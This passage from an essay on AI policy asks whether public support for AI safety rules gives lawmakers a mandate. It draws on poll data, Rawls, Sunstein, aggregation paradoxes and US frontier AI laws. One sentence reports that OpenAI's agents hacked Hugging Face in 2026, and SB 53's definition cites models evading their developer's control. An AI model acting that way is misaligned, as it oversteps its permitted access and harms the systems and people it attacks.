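The parties also did not offer voters a clear choice on AI safety. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic) on several aspects of AI policy. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages on safety were close. Voters who wanted fewer data centers therefore had a reason to prefer Democrats, but those who wanted frontier models tested before release could not tell from party alone which candidate was more likely to require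 testing.

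## Agreement on a measure for different reasons

Like votes against data centers, support for AI safety rules comes from people with many different concerns. People who argue for a mandate assume that these differences do not matter, because support for a measure counts whatever the reason for it. This assumption holds as long as officials claim support only for the measure itself, but it becomes unreliable when they use the measure in ways that serve one group of supporters and ignore the others.

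### What people fear and what they support

Quinnipiac's September survey, which asked about safety standards, also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, while 12% gave no opinion. The 52% may still worry about catastrophe, since a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would be a human using AI to harm humanity. But loss of control is probably not the main reason most of them would have for supporting safety standards.

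Many people have more than one reason to support AI rules. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, so at least about 60% must have wanted both. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported each aim, but the parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

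Neither survey linked people's fears to their views on particular rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) came closer, using a telephone survey of 1,506 people, which the German government had commissioned in June 2023. About 90% of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI. The paper used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others, to calculate how much of the variation in support each answer explained. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained 0.4%, compared with 33% for opinions on whether the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough, 13% for voting intention, and 12% for having recently seen or heard about AI in the media.

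Respondents who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, explained why in their own words. Some mentioned jobs, and others mentioned loss of control, misuse or data privacy. In the model, none of these answers helped predict whether a person wanted legal requirements. Someone afraid of unemployment was about as likely to want them as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

This result helps defenders of a mandate less than it seems to. Nine in ten people agreed, which leaves little variation to explain, and the model leaves out links too weak to detect in a sample of this size. Cremaschi and colleagues also acknowledge that a survey taken at a single time is weak evidence about causes. Fear seemed to matter more for how strict people wanted the rules to be. According to the model, 48% of people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI thought the European rules were not strict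 enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear.

An international experiment found similarly broad agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The gap was about the same for AI at work, in policing and in war, although the dangers are very different. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulation, but occupation and political ideology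 made no significant difference.

None of this shows why any particular person supports a particular rule. A woman whose greatest fear about AI is losing her job may support testing because of a news story about a chatbot and a teenager. In these surveys, the pollsters didn't ask supporters of a rule for their reasons. They also didn't use a better method, which would be to describe the same rule to everyone, give each half of the sample a different purpose for it, and compare support.

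### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose three people support a law requiring independent tests of the most powerful AI models before release. A parent worries that a chatbot could encourage her son to harm himself. A trucker hopes the tests will delay the software that might replace him. A biosecurity expert fears that a model could help someone create a pandemic virus. Philosophers and legal scholars have several theories of such agreements, which differ in what they require and what they are supposed to justify.

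The most demanding kind of agreement is an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could remain stable when its citizens would always disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He thought they could share a conception of justice for society's main institutions, with each citizen supporting it for reasons drawn from their own outlook. In his example, one person accepts basic liberties because her religion teaches toleration, and another because he follows the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no wider doctrine but thinks the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh others. All three support the liberties on moral grounds, so none would abandon them if people who shared their outlook came to dominate society.

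Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. He compared it to a treaty between two rival states, which each side keeps because it would lose too much by breaking it. He thought toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could only have been a truce of this kind, because both believed that rulers should suppress heresy. If either side had become strong enough, it would have stopped tolerating the other.

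The agreement on testing does not fit well as either an overlapping consensus or a modus vivendi. It concerns a single law, which is much narrower than a conception of justice, and fear of unemployment is not a religious or philosophical doctrine. The three supporters may share an overlapping consensus on something deeper, such as the government's duty to protect lives, but many opponents of testing would share it too. The agreement is also not much like a modus vivendi, because the supporters are not opponents who have agreed to stop fighting. That term would better describe a deal in which AI companies accepted testing because they feared a ban, then lobbied to repeal the testing law once that threat had passed.

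Rawls's question about power is still a useful test. If the parent could write the law alone, she might require tests for self-harm and leave out bioweapons. The expert might do the opposite, and the trucker might skip testing and ban driverless trucks. They agree on a general testing law partly because none of them can get exactly what they want.

Agreements based on self-interest may be more stable than Rawls thought. In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (2021), the political scientist Jacqueline Basu uses formal models of democracy to argue that self-interested citizens can have good reason to restrain themselves and keep cooperating even when power shifts. For example, a party that has just won an election may respect its opponents' rights because it expects to lose a later one. But Basu is discussing democratic government as a whole, and a coalition risks much less by dropping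 a single law.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's theory of incompletely theorized agreements fits the three supporters better. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he describes how people can agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on the deeper theory behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have obligations to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Rawls was mainly interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can agree on abstract principles, whereas Sunstein is mainly interested in the reverse.

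Sunstein thinks such agreements let busy people decide without first settling questions that have divided philosophers for centuries. He also thinks the losing side loses less, because nobody has officially rejected their deepest convictions. In the same way, the parent can support testing without accepting the expert's forecasts about pandemics, and the expert can support it without a view on how much time teenagers should spend with chatbots.

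However, Sunstein also uses the term for looser agreements, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. If the three supporters had read a bill that listed specific tests, they would agree on something fairly close to a particular result, but if they had only told a pollster that companies should test AI for safety, they would agree on little beyond that principle. Sunstein points out that people who never took part in such an agreement often fill in the details. Most of the AI polls are evidence of this looser kind of agreement.

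Theories of public justification instead concern when a government may force people to obey a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out the principle that a coercive law is justified to a public only if each member has a sufficient reason to endorse it. Convergence theorists, including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, allow these reasons to differ from person to person. In the encyclopedia's example, two people trade apples for bananas, and each has a reason to accept the trade without needing to share or even know the other's. Vallier's *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010) defends this view, but more philosophers side with consensus theorists such as Jonathan Quong, who think that only reasons citizens can share may justify a law.

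The supporters of testing easily meet the convergence theorists' standard among themselves, since each has a reason to support it, and they come close to meeting Quong's standard. Much of the philosophical debate is about religious reasons, which unbelievers may be unable to accept at all. But the trucker can see that a chatbot encouraging self-harm is a reason for testing, and the parent can see that a pandemic would be terrible. They disagree about which danger is most likely or urgent, but hardly at all about what counts as harm. People can therefore support AI rules for different reasons without being deeply divided.

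But public justification requires a law to be justified to everyone, including the 9% who opposed safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. Critics object that hardly any law could survive if one person's good reason were enough to defeat it. Gaus replied that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule, so they have sufficient reason to accept many laws they would not have chosen. An engineer who finds a testing law clumsy might accept it as better than no law, but another who thinks it would do more harm than no law would not, and a poll can't settle whether that second engineer is right.

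Most of these theorists also consider what people would endorse if they had adequate information, rather than what they say now. If testing takes three weeks, it will not save the trucker's job, so his reason for supporting the law rests on a mistake. The expert's reason also applies to him, since a pandemic could kill him too, but he may never have thought about it. A philosopher can use that reason to argue that the law is justified to him, but a politician cannot use it to claim that he asked for the law.

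### An agreement among people who study AI

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy researchers in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Some of these researchers concentrated on near-term problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on long-term dangers, including threats to the survival of whole societies. Stix and Maas thought the gap between the groups was often exaggerated. They also thought the groups could support the same policies for different reasons where they still disagreed, provided that the disagreement was hard to resolve and the practical problem was urgent.

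Part of the case is historical. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of scientists and other scholars who opposed anti-missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped persuade officials, which prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and missed a chance to promote responsible development. Stix and Maas feared that if AI researchers also quarrelled publicly, policymakers would treat them as competing interest groups.

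Stix and Maas suggest several policies that both groups could support. One is a norm of caution about publishing research that others could misuse. Some people would support it to stop criminals from exploiting today's models, and others because they worry about the open release of much more advanced ones. Another is regulation to stop governments or companies from secretly manipulating what people see and believe. That would protect citizens' independence now, and might prevent one generation from using AI to impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas add that these rules don't have to assume that AI will advance quickly, but would still work if it did. A requirement to test each new model is a good example, because evaluators can add tests as models gain abilities.

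Stix and Maas warn that the parties to such an agreement may not know where it ends until a new question divides them. The parties may also settle on one policy too early, ending a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. For these reasons, Stix and Maas regard such an agreement as a stopgap and think deeper debate is necessary in the long run. They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute. They think the worst outcome would be agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a certification scheme with named tests. The groups would then have stopped discussing their differences without gaining a useful policy.

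All these problems are worse for the public than for researchers. Researchers know they disagree, and they can meet, decide what their agreement covers, and revise it when something changes. A parent and a biosecurity expert who give a pollster the same answer have never talked to each other, and neither has accepted a compromise or promised to stand by one.

Agreement has become easier since 2021 because near-term and long-term concerns about AI are now closer together. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, people worried about ordinary computer security and people worried about losing control of AI had the same incident to investigate.

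### Why a supporter's reasons might not matter

In a democracy, people do not usually have to justify their votes, and officials count votes even from people who misunderstood the question or acted out of spite. Legislators also often vote for the same bill for different reasons. In 2018, the US Senate passed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences, by 87 votes to 12. Some supporters wanted to reduce racial disparities, some wanted to save money, and some believed for religious reasons that offenders deserve a second chance. People do not generally think the law has less authority because its supporters had different reasons.

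Anyone who discounts support because of the reasons behind it should be ready to discount opposition in the same way. Some opponents of AI regulation fear that China will get ahead, others distrust federal bureaucrats, and others own shares in AI companies. If the parent's support for testing doesn't count because she isn't worried about pandemics, it is hard to see why an investor's opposition should count when he isn't worried about China. Officials who could choose which reasons to accept could dismiss almost any majority they disliked.

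A poll or ballot measure that asks about testing itself can show that people support testing without showing why. Dahl's objection to presidential mandates, that votes don't reveal voters' reasons, therefore doesn't apply. Reasons matter in his case only because people voted for a candidate and politicians want to infer support for the candidate's policies.

Reasons do matter when officials want to go beyond the measure people were asked about, because they are evidence of what else those people would support. Someone who supports testing because she fears a pandemic would probably also support stricter security for biological data, but officials can't assume that of someone who supports testing to protect her son. Neither reason makes the support for testing any weaker.

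### When conditions change

Because people have different reasons for supporting a law, events can affect their support differently. If Congress banned companion chatbots for children, the parent might stop caring about tests. If the tests turned out to be quick, the trucker would see that they could not protect his job. The biosecurity expert could then be almost alone in defending the law. Stix and Maas expected agreements among researchers to be brittle for much the same reason.

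However, a majority can be more durable when its members support a measure for different reasons. In an invented example, 70 out of 100 voters support testing, 30 of them for the sake of children, 25 because of jobs and 15 because of catastrophic risk. If a new child-safety law leads half of the first group to lose interest, 55 voters still support testing. If all 70 had been thinking of children, only 35 would remain. The size of the effect depends on the real proportions, but the same reasoning applies to any coalition whose members' concerns fade at different times. Having different reasons doesn't protect a majority against an event that affects everyone at once, such as a recession that makes people less willing to slow down any industry.

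Losing a reason to support a law is also different from gaining a reason to oppose it. A parent who is no longer worried has no obvious motive to demand that Congress repeal the tests. If the mandate is only permission, it can continue despite her indifference, but her indifference seriously weakens any claim by officials that she instructed them to keep the tests.

Changing conditions would matter much more for a multi-year halt to frontier AI development. Such a halt would have drawbacks for as long as it lasted, and people whose own fears had eased would have more and more reason to oppose it. The parent might want an AI tutor for her son, and the trucker might want a medicine that AI could help discover. A government that began a halt with the support of a mixed coalition would need to check regularly that the coalition still existed.

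### When someone has to apply the rule

People who support a testing law for different reasons may disagree about how to apply it. Suppose an evaluator has six weeks to examine a model and finds that it gives no help with bioweapons but sometimes encourages users to harm themselves. The parent would want to block its release, the expert might release it with a warning, and the trucker would prefer that the evaluation never finish. If the evaluator had time for only one more week of tests, the parent and the expert would disagree about what to test next.

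Rawls argued that agreement on principles of justice is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and decide what the principles require. He recommended that citizens rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. That works fairly well for some AI tests, such as whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions or encourages self-harm, because other people can repeat them. It works less well for loss of control, where the main question is often what a model would do in circumstances that evaluators cannot safely create.

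Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that people's concerns also affect whom they want to enforce the rules. Respondents preferred governments to be in charge rather than technology companies when the proposals were about policing or war, but had no clear preference when they were about the workplace. The preference for international rules was stronger for war than for work or policing. So people who agree that safety should come first can disagree about who should ensure it, depending on which danger they have in mind.

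The Endangered Species Act shows how such a disagreement can develop. Congress passed the law in 1973 with hardly any opposition, and many members were probably thinking of animals such as the bald eagle. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that the law prevented the government from completing a dam in Tennessee because the dam threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. To people who believed every species has a right to exist, the law was working as it should, but people who valued species for their usefulness could reasonably ask whether saving this fish justified giving up the dam. Congress soon created a committee that could grant exemptions, and when the committee refused one for the dam, Congress itself exempted the dam.

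The law is still in force despite the dispute. Legislators found out where their agreement ended and amended the law accordingly, which is the best reply to the objection about application. Almost every regulatory law leaves some questions open, and Sunstein observes that Congress could often create large agencies only because its members settled for vague standards, such as a requirement that rules be "feasible". If a mandate required agreement on every application, governments would rarely have one.

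Regulators can also sometimes apply a rule without settling its purpose. Sunstein describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on whether punishment should give criminals what they deserve or deter crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. AI regulators can't do this yet, because they have no long record of past decisions to average. They would have to make more choices of their own, and Congress would need to give them more guidance.

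Congress could often avoid the conflict in AI testing by requiring several kinds of test. An evaluator can check for both self-harm and bioweapons risks, and the second test doesn't make the first less useful. Legislators would still have to settle how much each test should cost and which failures should block a release, but these are ordinary disputes on which people with different fears could compromise. Supporters who want only delay are harder to satisfy, because an efficient evaluator would shorten the delay. Their support for testing still counts, but it can't justify making the tests slow.

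If regulators tested only for bioweapons and loss of control, the parent and the trucker would probably not object, since neither wants to die in a pandemic. The government could still say it had their permission, but not that it was following their instructions, because it would have left out the test the parent wanted and done nothing about the trucker's job.

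## How many supporters share the concern about catastrophe

The parent, the trucker and the biosecurity expert each represent a group of voters, and the case for a mandate depends partly on how large each group is. A measure can win easily even if no single reason for it has majority support. Pollsters have not published tables showing the sizes of these groups, but their published figures are enough to calculate some limits. Most Americans both support safety standards and are concerned about catastrophe if concern is defined loosely, but fewer than half can fit both descriptions if it is defined strictly.

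### A majority with no shared ground

Suppose 100 voters are deciding whether AI companies must let independent evaluators test models before release. Each supporter has exactly one ground.

| Voters | Child safety | Jobs | Catastrophic risk | Supports testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | No | No | No | No |
| Total "yes" | 30 | 25 | 25 | 80 |

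Testing wins by 80 votes to 20, but at least 70 voters reject each reason for it. If Congress limited the tests to catastrophic risk, support might fall to 25 votes. It might also stay much higher, since a voter who wants tests for child safety could still prefer tests for bioweapons to no tests. The 80 votes for testing in general don't show which would happen.

This is a version of the doctrinal paradox, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered while studying courts. Their paper *The Many as One* (2004) uses the example of three judges deciding a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Suppose the first judge thinks both are true, the second thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, and the third thinks there was a breach but no valid contract. Two judges accept each condition, but only one thinks the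 defendant is liable. The defendant therefore wins if the judges vote on the whole case, but loses if they vote on each issue.

Real courts occasionally face this problem. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes an American antitrust case in which two of three appeal judges thought, for different reasons, that a lawsuit should not go ahead, but a majority rejected each reason. One of the two, Judge Ambro, followed the majority on each issue, even though this meant voting against the outcome he thought correct.

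Liability in the contract case requires both conditions, whereas a voter needs only one ground to support AI testing. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives an example with the same structure as the testing vote. Every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty and others for its biodiversity, its religious importance or the tourists it attracts. When they try to agree on a statement of why they are protecting it, a majority rejects every wording.

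Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit showed that the problem extends beyond courts and majority voting. List (2002) sets out their result in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Suppose a group has to judge several logically connected statements, such as two reasons and a conclusion that depends on them. It wants a voting method that works for any combination of consistent individual opinions, counts everyone equally, and decides each statement only from people's opinions on that statement, using the same rule every time. List and Pettit proved that no such method can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not help in the testing example, because more than two-thirds support testing and more than two-thirds reject each ground. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive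 dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, distinguishes this general inconsistency, the discursive dilemma, from the problem of a court's choice between voting methods.

List proved that a group's majority judgements are consistent if its members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The voters in the table can't do this, because each of the three groups would need to be at an end of the line. The voters could line up from the most worried to the least if everyone who feared catastrophe also worried about jobs, and everyone who worried about jobs also worried about children. Then, if 80 supported testing, all 80 would share the concern about children.

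Real opinion is probably somewhere in between, since many people have several worries about AI. List calculated that if a large group judges three possible reasons for a policy independently, and each person has between a 21% and a 50% chance of accepting each reason, a majority will almost certainly support the policy even though most people reject each individual reason. If the chance is above 50% for even one of the reasons, this almost never happens. So it matters a great deal whether concern about catastrophe is closer to 70% or to 30%, and Quinnipiac's poll gives figures near both, depending on how strong the concern has to be to count.

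### Conclusions or reasons

When majorities conflict in this way, a group can go by the vote on the conclusion or by the votes on the reasons. In the testing example, going by the conclusion passes a law that 80 voters want, while going by the reasons passes no law, because a majority rejects each reason.

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks which method suits a democracy that values public reasoning. Kornhauser and Sager report that he favours deciding by reasons, because a group that imposes something on its members should act on principles it has openly adopted and they have had a chance to contest. This argument has some force for AI, since a company that has to delay a product for safety tests can fairly ask what danger the tests are meant to detect, and saying that most people wanted tests doesn't fully answer that question.

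Kornhauser and Sager reject a general rule that groups should decide by voting on reasons rather than conclusions. When three friends choose a restaurant, nobody thinks the two who prefer the bistro should lose because one likes the food and the other likes the short walk. That example is about preferences, but whether AI might kill people is a factual question. For such questions, Kornhauser and Sager think the better method depends on how confident people are in their reasons and in their conclusions.

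Kornhauser and Sager's more important point is that people can be surer of a conclusion than of any argument for it. They imagine a community in which a third of people want to ease abortion restrictions for the sake of equality, a third want to ease them for the sake of autonomy, and a third want to keep them. Two-thirds reject each argument for change, but two-thirds also think the present law is unjust, and Kornhauser and Sager say this shared judgement is itself a reason to change it. Similarly, the 80 supporters of testing may all think that companies should not release powerful products without independent examination, and may care more about that than about their separate fears.

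Deciding by reasons also gives too much power to whoever lists the reasons. In the testing example, if the ballot replaced "child safety" and "catastrophic risk" with one reason, "physical harm to people", 55 of the 100 voters would accept it and testing would pass. If the ballot split catastrophic risk into misuse and loss of control, each would win fewer votes than the combined reason does now. Opponents could defeat almost any popular measure by splitting the reasons for it finely enough.

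So it makes more sense to count the 80 votes as support for testing. But officials who do so can't also say that voters endorsed the argument about catastrophe, because voters rejected it 75 to 25.

### When a package loses although its parts win

If Congress combines several AI rules in one bill, a majority of voters can oppose the bill even when a majority supports each rule. Suppose a bill would require testing, make companies liable for harm, and slow down development. Two of five voters want all three rules, while each of the other three wants a different rule and opposes the remaining two. Each rule then has a majority of three to two, but three of the five voters oppose most of the bill. The bill would lose if people support a bill only when they agree with more than half of it.

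The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Party X's election win with the less popular position on every issue has the same structure. As List notes, Anscombe's paradox differs from the doctrinal paradox because it doesn't involve logical connections between the questions. For example, someone can consistently want testing and oppose liability.

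Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides on the separate issues average at least 75% of the vote. The paradox requires more than half of voters to agree with the majority on fewer than half of the issues. The winning sides must then average less than 75%, even if all other voters agree with the majority on every issue.

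By this test, the most popular AI rules are safe to combine. Verasight made respondents either support or oppose each rule, and found 89% support for disclosing test results, 89% for independent review and 80% for a federal power to block dangerous systems, an average of 86%. Opposition to the three rules adds up to 11 + 11 + 20 = 42 points. Anyone who opposes two or more of the rules is counted at least twice in that total, so at most 21% of adults can do so.

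A broader package might not avoid the paradox. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, testing by government experts had 59% support and shared international standards had 55%. An average that low doesn't rule out the paradox, though it doesn't show that the paradox would occur. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) mentions that the paradox also can't occur if no two voters disagree on more than about 41% of the issues, which for a package of three rules means no more than one. A national electorate wouldn't meet this condition, because it is bound to include some people who want every rule and others who want none.

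Wagner's rule in this form also counts every issue equally. A start-up founder might support testing and disclosure but oppose the whole bill because she thinks its liability rule would bankrupt her. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) proves that the 75% rule still works if each voter's opinion on an issue is weighted by how much the issue matters to them. Polls on AI rules rarely measure how much each issue matters to respondents.

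Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking about the whole bill, as the poll reported by Common Dreams did for the Sanders and Casar bill. But support for the whole bill doesn't show whether people wanted the ban on superintelligence, the pause, the new federal regulator or all of them.

### Limits on the overlap

Polls usually report how many people support a measure and how many have a concern, but not how many do both. The two totals still limit the overlap. If a share *s* support a measure and a share *c* have a concern, the share who do both is at least *s* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that number is negative) and at most the smaller of *s* and *c*. For example, if 70 out of 100 people own a car and 60 own a bicycle, at most 60 can own both. At least 30 must own both, because only 30 people don't own a car.

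The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards. The table shows how much that group could overlap with people who gave other answers in the same poll.

| Answer | Share of adults | Smallest overlap with support | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| Very concerned about this | 38% | 24% | 38% |
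| More concerned about autonomous AI agents than about human misuse | 33% | 19% | 33% |
| Not so much trust, or none, in leaders of AI companies | 74% | 60% | 74% |

The first row supports the case for a mandate. Most adults both support the standards and have at least some concern about human survival, which follows from the totals without any assumption about who gave which answer. Even if both figures were too high by the poll's margin of error of 3.5 points, the overlap would still be at least 52%.

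Being "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival is a mild attitude. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 38% of adults are very concerned. Even if all of them support the standards, at least 48% of adults, more than half of the supporters, want the standards without being very concerned about survival. It would therefore be wrong to say that most Americans both want safety standards and are very concerned about human survival.

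The third row is a stricter test than catastrophic-risk policy as a whole requires. People had to choose one danger, and those who chose human misuse may also fear catastrophe. The 33% is a better guide to how many people see AI acting on its own as the greater danger, and they are a minority whether or not they support standards.

### Having a concern and acting on it

Even the 59% minimum doesn't show that 59% of adults support standards because they are concerned about human survival. Someone who holds both views may want standards mainly for another reason, and may support them just as much if convinced that AI could never threaten humanity.

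The last row of the table shows that an overlap is weak evidence of people's motives. Between 60% and 74% of adults both distrust AI executives and support standards, almost the same range as for concern about survival. Someone could use these figures to argue that the public wants standards because it distrusts the companies, and the argument would be as good as the one based on concern about survival. At least 33% of adults (the sum of the three shares minus 200%) support standards, are concerned about survival and distrust the executives. We can't tell from their answers whether concern or distrust matters more to them, or whether either matters.

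A first step would be a cross-tabulation, which shows how people who gave one answer responded to another question. Suppose 90% of the people concerned about survival support standards, compared with 75% of everyone else. This would fit Quinnipiac's totals, and about 66% of respondents would hold both views. It would also suggest that the concern makes only a modest difference. If the figures were instead 100% and 48%, which also fit the totals, the concern would look much more important. Researchers would still have to check whether the concerned people differed in other ways, such as distrusting companies more.

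Pollsters could tabulate support for safety rules by concern about catastrophe with little extra work, using answers they already have. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) runs to 82 pages and divides voters by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but not by their concerns about AI. In the same poll, 71% of voters supported required safety tests and 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, so between 55% and 71% must have held both views. If true agreement about the risk was only about 66%, as YouGov's largest wording effect would imply, the range becomes 37% to 66%, and a majority may not have held both views. The institute could replace either range with an exact figure for its sample.

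Asking people for their reasons would add information that a cross-tabulation can't provide. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a survey in which respondents rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, and "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons. This is some of the best evidence that many people take the worst outcomes seriously. But people's reasons for wanting advanced AI tested may differ from their reasons for not wanting it built, and when they rate several reasons highly, we can't tell which one they would act on.

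The Maryland surveys come closer, because respondents rated the arguments for a particular proposal and then decided on it. According to the University of Maryland, between 74% and 81% found each argument for a treaty against autonomous weapons convincing, including the argument that the risk of such weapons getting out of control was too high. Since 74% supported the treaty, at least 48% must have both supported it and found that argument convincing. But, as with the proposal on testing, majorities also found the opposing arguments convincing, so a high rating for an argument doesn't show that anyone based their answer on it.

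Pollsters could ask supporters of AI testing to choose their main reason, then ask whether they would still want the tests if that reason turned out to be mistaken. But people are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so a split-sample experiment that gives each half a different purpose for the same law would provide better evidence. One half could hear about immediate problems, such as the incorrect information and unfair treatment that the Program for Public Consultation (2025) described in its introduction, and the other half about bioweapons and loss of control.

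The experiment should also vary what the tests cover. One random group would consider tests for all serious dangers, and another would consider tests only for catastrophic risk. Both groups would hear the same costs and objections. If 80% supported the general tests and 75% supported the narrower ones, officials would have little need to know each supporter's reasons. If only 25% supported the narrower tests, most people who support the general tests would not support the narrower ones.

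## Whether support for a general rule covers a specific law

Most American laws on frontier AI impose duties that apply only to catastrophic risk. The final premise in the argument for a mandate is that the majorities who want AI safety rules also support these laws. But pollsters describe a rule in a sentence or two, while the FRONTIER Act runs to 74 pages, and people who agree with the short description can disagree about the details. Existing support covers disclosure and independent audits fairly well, a power to stop a dangerous model less well, and an open-ended pause poorly.

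### Three laws and two bills

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Official who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | None |
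| FRONTIER Act (federal) | In committee, under revision | Licensed outside assessors for the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal) | Introduced, not passed | No superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced AI | A new federal agency |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of the Californian law, whose definition of catastrophic risk Illinois and the FRONTIER Act largely follow. The definition covers foreseeable incidents in which a frontier model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or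 to a crime such as murder or theft.

A catastrophe in this sense can be far smaller than human extinction. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which is 100 million times SB 53's threshold of 50. A voter who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction can still support SB 53 to prevent smaller disasters, just as she supports airport security.

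SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish their safety plans, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They don't have to use outside testers, but they must disclose the extent to which they did.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The final version omits the third-party audits required in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Some of the act's content is not yet settled, because the state's financial regulator has broad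 authority to write further rules.

The Illinois law does require audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak plan could do well by following it.

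The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further by having licensed outsiders judge at least every six months whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan now wants to place evaluators permanently inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections.

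The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more drastic. Its full text was not yet public when Sanders announced it in September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary describes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Both federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

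### What voters leave to legislators

Legislators routinely settle details that the public has never considered. People who want safe bridges rarely have a view on how thick the steel should be, and few people think building codes lack authority for that reason.

This reply is good when the details serve a purpose that supporters share, but weaker when the details determine whom the law protects. If drivers campaigned for safer bridges, a legislature that passed a law on railway bridges could not fairly claim to have filled in the details.

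A reasonable test is that support for a general rule covers a specific law if most supporters would still accept the law after learning its aim, scope and cost. People can accept a law without preferring it. The parent might wish that a testing law did more for children and still think it better than nothing. The test therefore suits claims that the public permits a law, while a claim that the public has called for the law would require supporters to want the law itself.

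Most supporters of a rule may still be a minority of the public. If 80% of people support testing and 60% of them accept the actual law, only 48% of the public accepts it. When a rule has 89% support, a law based on it has a majority if at least 57% of the rule's supporters accept it. When the rule has 58% support, about 87% of its supporters must accept the law. These figures assume that no opponents of the rule accept the law, which is probably too pessimistic for a mild law.

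### Which hazards and which models

Suppose a chatbot encourages the parent's son to kill himself. His death would be outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 victims. Even 60 such deaths over a year would not count, because they would not come from a single incident.

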